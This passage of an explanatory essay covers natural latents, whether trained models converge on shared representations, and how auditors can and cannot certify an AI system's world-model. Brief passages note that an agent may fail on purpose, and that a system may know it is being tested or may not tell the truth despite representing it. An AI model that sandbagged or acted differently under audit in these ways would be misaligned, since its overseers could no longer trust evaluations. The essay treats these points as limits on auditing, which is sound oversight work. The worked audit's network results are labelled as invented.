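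The bias accounts for all the information the batches share, but it isn't fully redundant, because one batch determines it only to within about 0.016. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine from one batch but weakens the mediation. If we divide the possible biases into ten equal ranges, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the range, and the batches still share about 1 bit given the range. Wider ranges reduce the uncertainty but increase the information the batches still share. Longer batches don't resolve this conflict, because they reveal finer differences in the bias, which fixed ranges ignore.

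Wentworth and Lorell informally describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of rolls. If the bias can take any value, the errors are small only relative to the information the batches share. That information grows by half a bit each time the batches double in length, while the errors can stay at around a bit. A coin drawn from the bag with one heads-heavy and one tails-heavy coin is a better example. The coin's identity satisfies the mediation property exactly, and a batch of 100 flips leaves less than a millionth of a bit of uncertainty about it.

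### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some value that can be computed from either one alone. In terms of sufficiency, the minimal summary of X₁ for predicting X₂ must carry the same information as the minimal summary of X₂ for predicting X₁.

Even simple data can fail this condition. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes a fair coin flip and a written record of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The flip and the record share 0.53 bits of information. But every combination of flip and record is possible, so only a constant can be calculated with certainty both from the flip alone and from the record alone, and a constant accounts for none of the shared information. If Alice treats the flip as the hidden variable and Bob treats the record as the hidden variable, they will make identical predictions,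 but neither can reliably work out the other's variable from their own.

### Objections and replies

Like the generalized theorem, this result depends on the choice of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are both to the left of a point or both to the right. If the variables are the two positions, the side is redundant, because either position alone determines it. Physicists also describe such a pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. This description is equally complete, but with these variables nothing is redundant.

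Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favors some ways of dividing the data over others. He argued that an agent's senses don't deliver mixtures of five distant places, and that how the agent describes each place internally makes no difference to the theory. One critic answered that describing many particles by their center of mass and their distances from it seems perfectly reasonable, even though it mixes distant places. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the data.

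Another objection is that the early theorems hold only in infinite limits, while useful concepts have a limited range. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but makes no predictable difference in another galaxy. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* shows how sensitive the results are to the way the limits are taken. It defines redundant information as whatever survives when the variables are repeatedly redrawn, a procedure Wentworth's maximum-entropy plan also used. Suppose we take 10,000 measurements of a stick, each with a typical error of 1 millimeter. In each round we redraw the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. The length drifts by about 0.14 millimeters in 100 rounds, but by about 14 millimeters in a million. Whether the length counts as redundant therefore depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds goes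 to infinity first.

The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection because it applies to a finite number of variables and gives errors in bits. The error bound grows with the number of parts, so it is poor for 1,000 separate rolls of a die but better when the rolls are grouped into two batches of 500.

The theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but that function may be impractical to compute, as in the case of the one-way permutation. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observed data, which separately trained networks do only approximately.

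### Do trained models converge?

None of these theorems shows that real networks learn the same summaries, so whether they do is largely an empirical question. Older evidence is mixed. According to *Natural Abstractions*, different image networks often learn similar circuits, but separate training runs of the language model BERT generalize differently to new tasks.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge toward a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. As part of their evidence, they ran 1,024 pictures through vision models and the matching texts through language models, then checked whether both kinds of model treated the same items as similar.

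Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on such tests by chance. When vectors have many more dimensions than there are items, even unrelated vectors look similar on some measures. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their texts, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They counted only the similarity above the level that shuffled items reach 5 percent of the time. If that level is 0.3, for example, a raw score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

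The correction weakened the evidence from measures that compare all the similarities or distances at once. For one standard measure, linear CKA, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that checks only whether items have the same ten nearest neighbors in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The overlap expected by chance on that measure is about 1 percent, whatever the size of the model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

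In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement is not just local. For each model, they built the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then counted the links each pair of models shared. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the scores necessarily fell, but the growth with model size faded too. They found the same pattern with 143 pairs of video and language models.

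This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbor, so at least half of its 1,023 links are nearest-neighbor links. This may be why the new measure and the nearest-neighbor measure rank the pairs of models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

Both measures can also miss a rearrangement like the one with four labels. Suppose each label has 256 items in a tight cluster, and two models arrange the clusters differently but keep the same order within each one. The items would have the same nearest neighbors in both models, and only 3 of the 1,023 links would connect different clusters.

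Two models may hold the same information even if the distances between their embeddings differ. Suppose one model gives three contexts the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second context is the nearest neighbor of the first. If another model triples the first coordinate, the third context becomes the nearest neighbor. The models can still give identical predictions, and a linear probe can recover the same quantities from both.

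A vision model and a language model also have different data and different targets, so sufficiency gives no reason to expect their summaries to match fully. At most, they should agree on the information that a picture and its text share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to show that two models represent the same thing, because the similarity could be a spurious correlation. It calls for tests based on how models use their representations in tasks. The language models in both 2026 convergence studies come from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are several years old, so the results may not hold for current models.

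## What an audit of a world-model can conclude

An auditor may have to certify that an AI system does or doesn't represent some fact about its environment. The examples so far have mostly been systems that predict symbols. Many AI systems also act, and there is an old argument that nothing can act well without a model of its world.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known version of the argument is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a system in a random state S, a regulator that makes a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. For a thermostat, S is the outside temperature, R is the heating and Z is the temperature of the room. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome without needless randomness.

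According to the theorem, a good regulator's response is a function of the system's state. To prove it, suppose the regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability toward the outcome that is already more common lowers the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not good. All of a good regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and if it has no needless randomness, it always responds to that state in the same way.

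Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. But a function can be constant, as *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out. If closing a valve keeps a tank at the same level in any weather, a device that always closes the valve is a good regulator, even though its response carries no information about the weather.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so an auditor can't conclude much from success at one task.

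### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Competence at many tasks is much stronger evidence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

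Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1−δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.0068 at depth 10,001.

To recover the probability P that pressing a button opens a door, the auditor has the agent press the button ten times. The agent's first move commits it to one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The auditor raises r from 0 to 10 and notes where the first move changes. If P = 0.3, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65, so an optimal agent switches at r = 3. From that switch, the auditor infers that P is near 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late,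 but not where one outcome is far more likely.

This method needs only the agent's choices, so it works even if the developer keeps the weights secret. It does not work on agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent picks the action most likely to reach its goal in the next state, so it makes the same choice whether two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind give no information about the size of any single transition probability.

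Success at one long-term objective also reveals little about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, for an observer with a uniform prior over environments with n states and m actions, the optimal policy for one reward carries exactly n·log m bits about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities.

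Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Poor performance also doesn't show that an agent lacks a model, since the agent may know its environment well but plan badly or fail on purpose. In their experiments, with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered model's accuracy. The model's average error still fell roughly as 1/√n.

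### Extensions and objections from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents, such as a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If P = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (0.240). Those two choices alone place P between 0.276 and 0.318.

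The extension to hidden states depends on goals that refer to the true state even when the agent can't see it, so the agent could achieve a goal without ever finding out that it had. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to observations, even an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Likewise, predicting the source whose two hidden states both produced fair coin flips didn't require knowing which state it was in.

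*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average and derives what an agent's memory must distinguish. In the source with two hidden states that switch with probability 0.1, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.690 after the record 1, 1 and 0.553 after 0, 1. An agent that bets on the next symbol should choose 1 both times, so it doesn't need to tell the records apart. But if it must choose between betting on a 1 and taking a lottery ticket that wins 60 percent of the time, it should bet after 1, 1 and take the ticket after 0, 1. If its memory is the same after both records, it loses at least 4 percent of its achievable success rate, averaged over the two. Nayebi proves that bets at even odds do not in general reveal the agent's full predictive state, but bets against lotteries with a range of odds can recover the probability of each event tested.

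*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. It proves that if an agent's choices depend only on the goal and the current state, and are not optimal, the agent will fail at some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that succeeds at one step 99 percent as often as an optimal agent succeeds only 37 percent as often when the goal repeats that step 100 times. Hardly any real agent can therefore be guaranteed to be competent at all deep goals.

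Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In one comparison at depth 100, their error bound was 0.0067, compared with 0.053 for the earlier theorem. In a 625-cell maze, an agent found near-optimal routes when its task depended on certified transitions, but otherwise often got stuck in loops.

The certification is seriously limited because the auditor must already know the true probability of a transition or have a good estimate of it. A transition is certified only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply, so this selection partly explains the low errors among certified transitions. The test agents also planned with a table of observed transition frequencies, so they had an explicit model from the start. Lu and colleagues draw no conclusion about uncertified transitions, where either a wrong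 model or bad planning could explain poor choices.

An auditor with access to an agent's value estimates can also use them to extract the agent's world-model. A Q-value is the total future reward that an agent expects from an action. It depends on the transition probabilities, so Q-values for enough different rewards can determine them. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens, 2026) applies this method to trained agents. One agent had learned to move a simulated arm to given positions. Policies trained entirely inside its extracted model were nearly optimal for goals about velocity, which the agent had never pursued. An agent can therefore hold information that is useful for goals outside its training.

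### Do agents with different goals keep the same information?

Suppose an agent sees the state of the world, stores one of a few labels, and later chooses an action from the label alone. If there are as many labels as states, or as many as actions, it can always act optimally. With fewer labels, what it should store depends on its goal. If there are enough actions, any way of grouping the states is best for some goal, because we can reward a different action for each group.

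The statistician David Blackwell proved that one summary is at least as useful as another for every goal exactly when the second can be calculated from the first, possibly with added noise. If neither can be calculated from the other in this way, the first is more useful for some goals and the second for others.

For example, suppose mornings are wet or dry and warm or cold, and each agent can store only one bit. An agent that only decides whether to take an umbrella stores whether it is wet, and one that only decides whether to take a coat stores whether it is cold. If both agents make both decisions and mind getting wet more than getting cold, they both store whether it is wet.

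The best summary can also change with the size of the memory. Suppose an agent must guess a number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, using only a stored label, and is scored by squared error. If its memory allows two labels, it should use one for 0–2 and the other for 3–5. With three labels, it should group the numbers as 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5, and the middle label no longer shows which half the number is in. An auditor who finds a concept in a small model therefore can't assume that a larger one keeps it.

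Nayebi proves that two agents' memories must match, up to relabeling, if both do almost perfectly on the same tasks and neither draws more distinctions than those tasks require. An auditor cannot confirm from performance alone that an agent draws no unnecessary distinctions.

### A worked audit

This example reuses the source that stays in its current state, A or B, with probability 0.9 and emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. Suppose an auditor must certify that a four-layer transformer trained to predict the symbols tracks the hidden state. The results below for the network and the control are invented, but the ideal values are calculated.

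The required summary is the belief in A. It is a single number, and storing it in 8 bits is enough to keep every prediction within 0.01 of the ideal one, so the auditor expects to find the belief along roughly one direction in the activations.

The main rival explanation is that the network uses only the last few symbols. To test this, the auditor compares ten 1s followed by 0, 1, 0, 1 with ten 0s followed by the same four symbols. The ideal belief in A is 0.653 after the first sequence and 0.420 after the second.

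| Test | Ideal | Network (invented) | Control that sees four symbols (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 after the history with ten 1s | 0.627 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Probability of a 1 after the history with ten 0s | 0.510 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| R² of a linear probe for the belief, ordinary histories | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Difference between the beliefs read from the two histories | 0.233 | 0.21 | 0 |

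The network's outputs show that it keeps something from before the last four symbols. The R² of 0.98 is poor evidence of this by itself, because the control reaches 0.96. The difference between the two chosen histories is much more informative.

Next, the auditor edits the second-layer activations after the history with ten 1s, so that the probe reads a belief of 0.2. The probability of a 1 should fall to 0.40, but it stays at 0.62. The edit fails because the auditor fitted the probe with ordinary regression, which can pick out a direction along which the activations hardly vary. When the auditor repeats the edit with a ridge probe, the probability falls to 0.41, which indicates that the network does use the belief.

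The auditor then lets the source emit a 1. If the network updated the edited belief, it would give another 1 a probability of 0.51. Instead it gives 0.67, close to the 0.68 that follows from the unedited history. The network apparently recomputed the belief from activations that the edit didn't change.

The auditor can certify that, on histories like those tested, the network holds a close approximation to the belief in A and uses it to predict the next symbol. The tests don't establish that the network carries this belief forward from symbol to symbol, or that it would track a source that switches more often.

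### Which inferences are valid

If a network's log loss on a distribution exceeds the lowest achievable value by ε bits, its summary of the past lacks, on average over that distribution, at most ε bits of what the past reveals about the next symbol. The summary can still lack information that rarely matters. For example, omitting a fact that is worth one bit in one context in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 bits to the average loss.

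A failed probe does not show that information is absent. Suppose a network stores two random bits and the auditor wants to know whether they differ. A linear regression on the two bits explains none of the variation in the answer, even though the bits together determine it. To prove absence, the auditor needs stronger evidence, such as two situations that differ in the relevant fact but leave the whole system in the same state. A memory limit can also prove absence, since a state of fixed size cannot hold an arbitrarily long string of random tokens.

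Sufficiency sets a minimum on the information a system keeps, but the system may keep more. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from the system's performance, however good, that it lacks other information, such as whether it is being tested.

Finding information in a system also does not show that the system uses it, which is why the audit needed an intervention. Even proof of use does not establish the system's goals or whether it is honest. Two agents can hold the same belief about a door while one tries to keep it open and the other shut. A model may have to represent the truth to predict what a liar will say, so an auditor who reads the truth from its activations has not learned whether the model will tell the truth.

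### Using the theory on real systems

The best argument for using sufficiency theory in audits is that the auditor can work out what to look for before looking. Someone who probes for 1,000 quantities at a 5 percent false-positive rate should expect about 50 false findings if none of them is present. Calculating the required summary first replaces that search with one target that has exact values, and identifies the histories that best separate the target from simpler explanations. Shai and colleagues ran this kind of test when they counted directions for the source with five independent parts.

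The strongest objection is that nobody can write down the ideal summary for natural text or the lowest achievable loss, so an auditor can't calculate ε. An auditor can instead study a game, a simulator or a variable planted in text, but the conclusion then applies only to that substitute.

This objection rules out certifying a language model's whole world-model by these methods. It is weaker for a single fact whose consequences the auditor can calculate, such as the position of a piece on a chessboard. Whether a user is lying is harder to audit, because there is no agreed way to calculate how likely a lying user would be to send each message.

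Work on recovering models from agents is still far from frontier systems. The experiments described above used simple control tasks in environments with 20 to 625 states. According to Nayebi, the number of test goals needed in the proof by Richens and colleagues is proportional to the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. At depth 100 with 5 actions, that is on the order of 200,000 goals for 20 states and 200 million for 625. Nayebi suggests that lottery bets could work for frontier agents in open-ended settings, since they test one event at a time, but the paper's results are theoretical.

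Researchers disagree about whether large language models have world-models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which cites Yann LeCun's view that models that generate text one token at a time lack them in principle. The small transformers that learned belief states are counterexamples to such a general claim, but they do not show how much of the world a large model represents.

Auditors of current agents also have to decide what counts as part of the system. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds that today's agents have only partial world-models, spread across prompts, weights, external databases, tools and the code that controls the agent, which makes them hard to inspect. If an agent writes the state of a task to a file, a probe of the network may not detect that state until the agent reads the file back. Behavioral tests of the whole agent avoid this problem, but they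 can't show which part holds the information.
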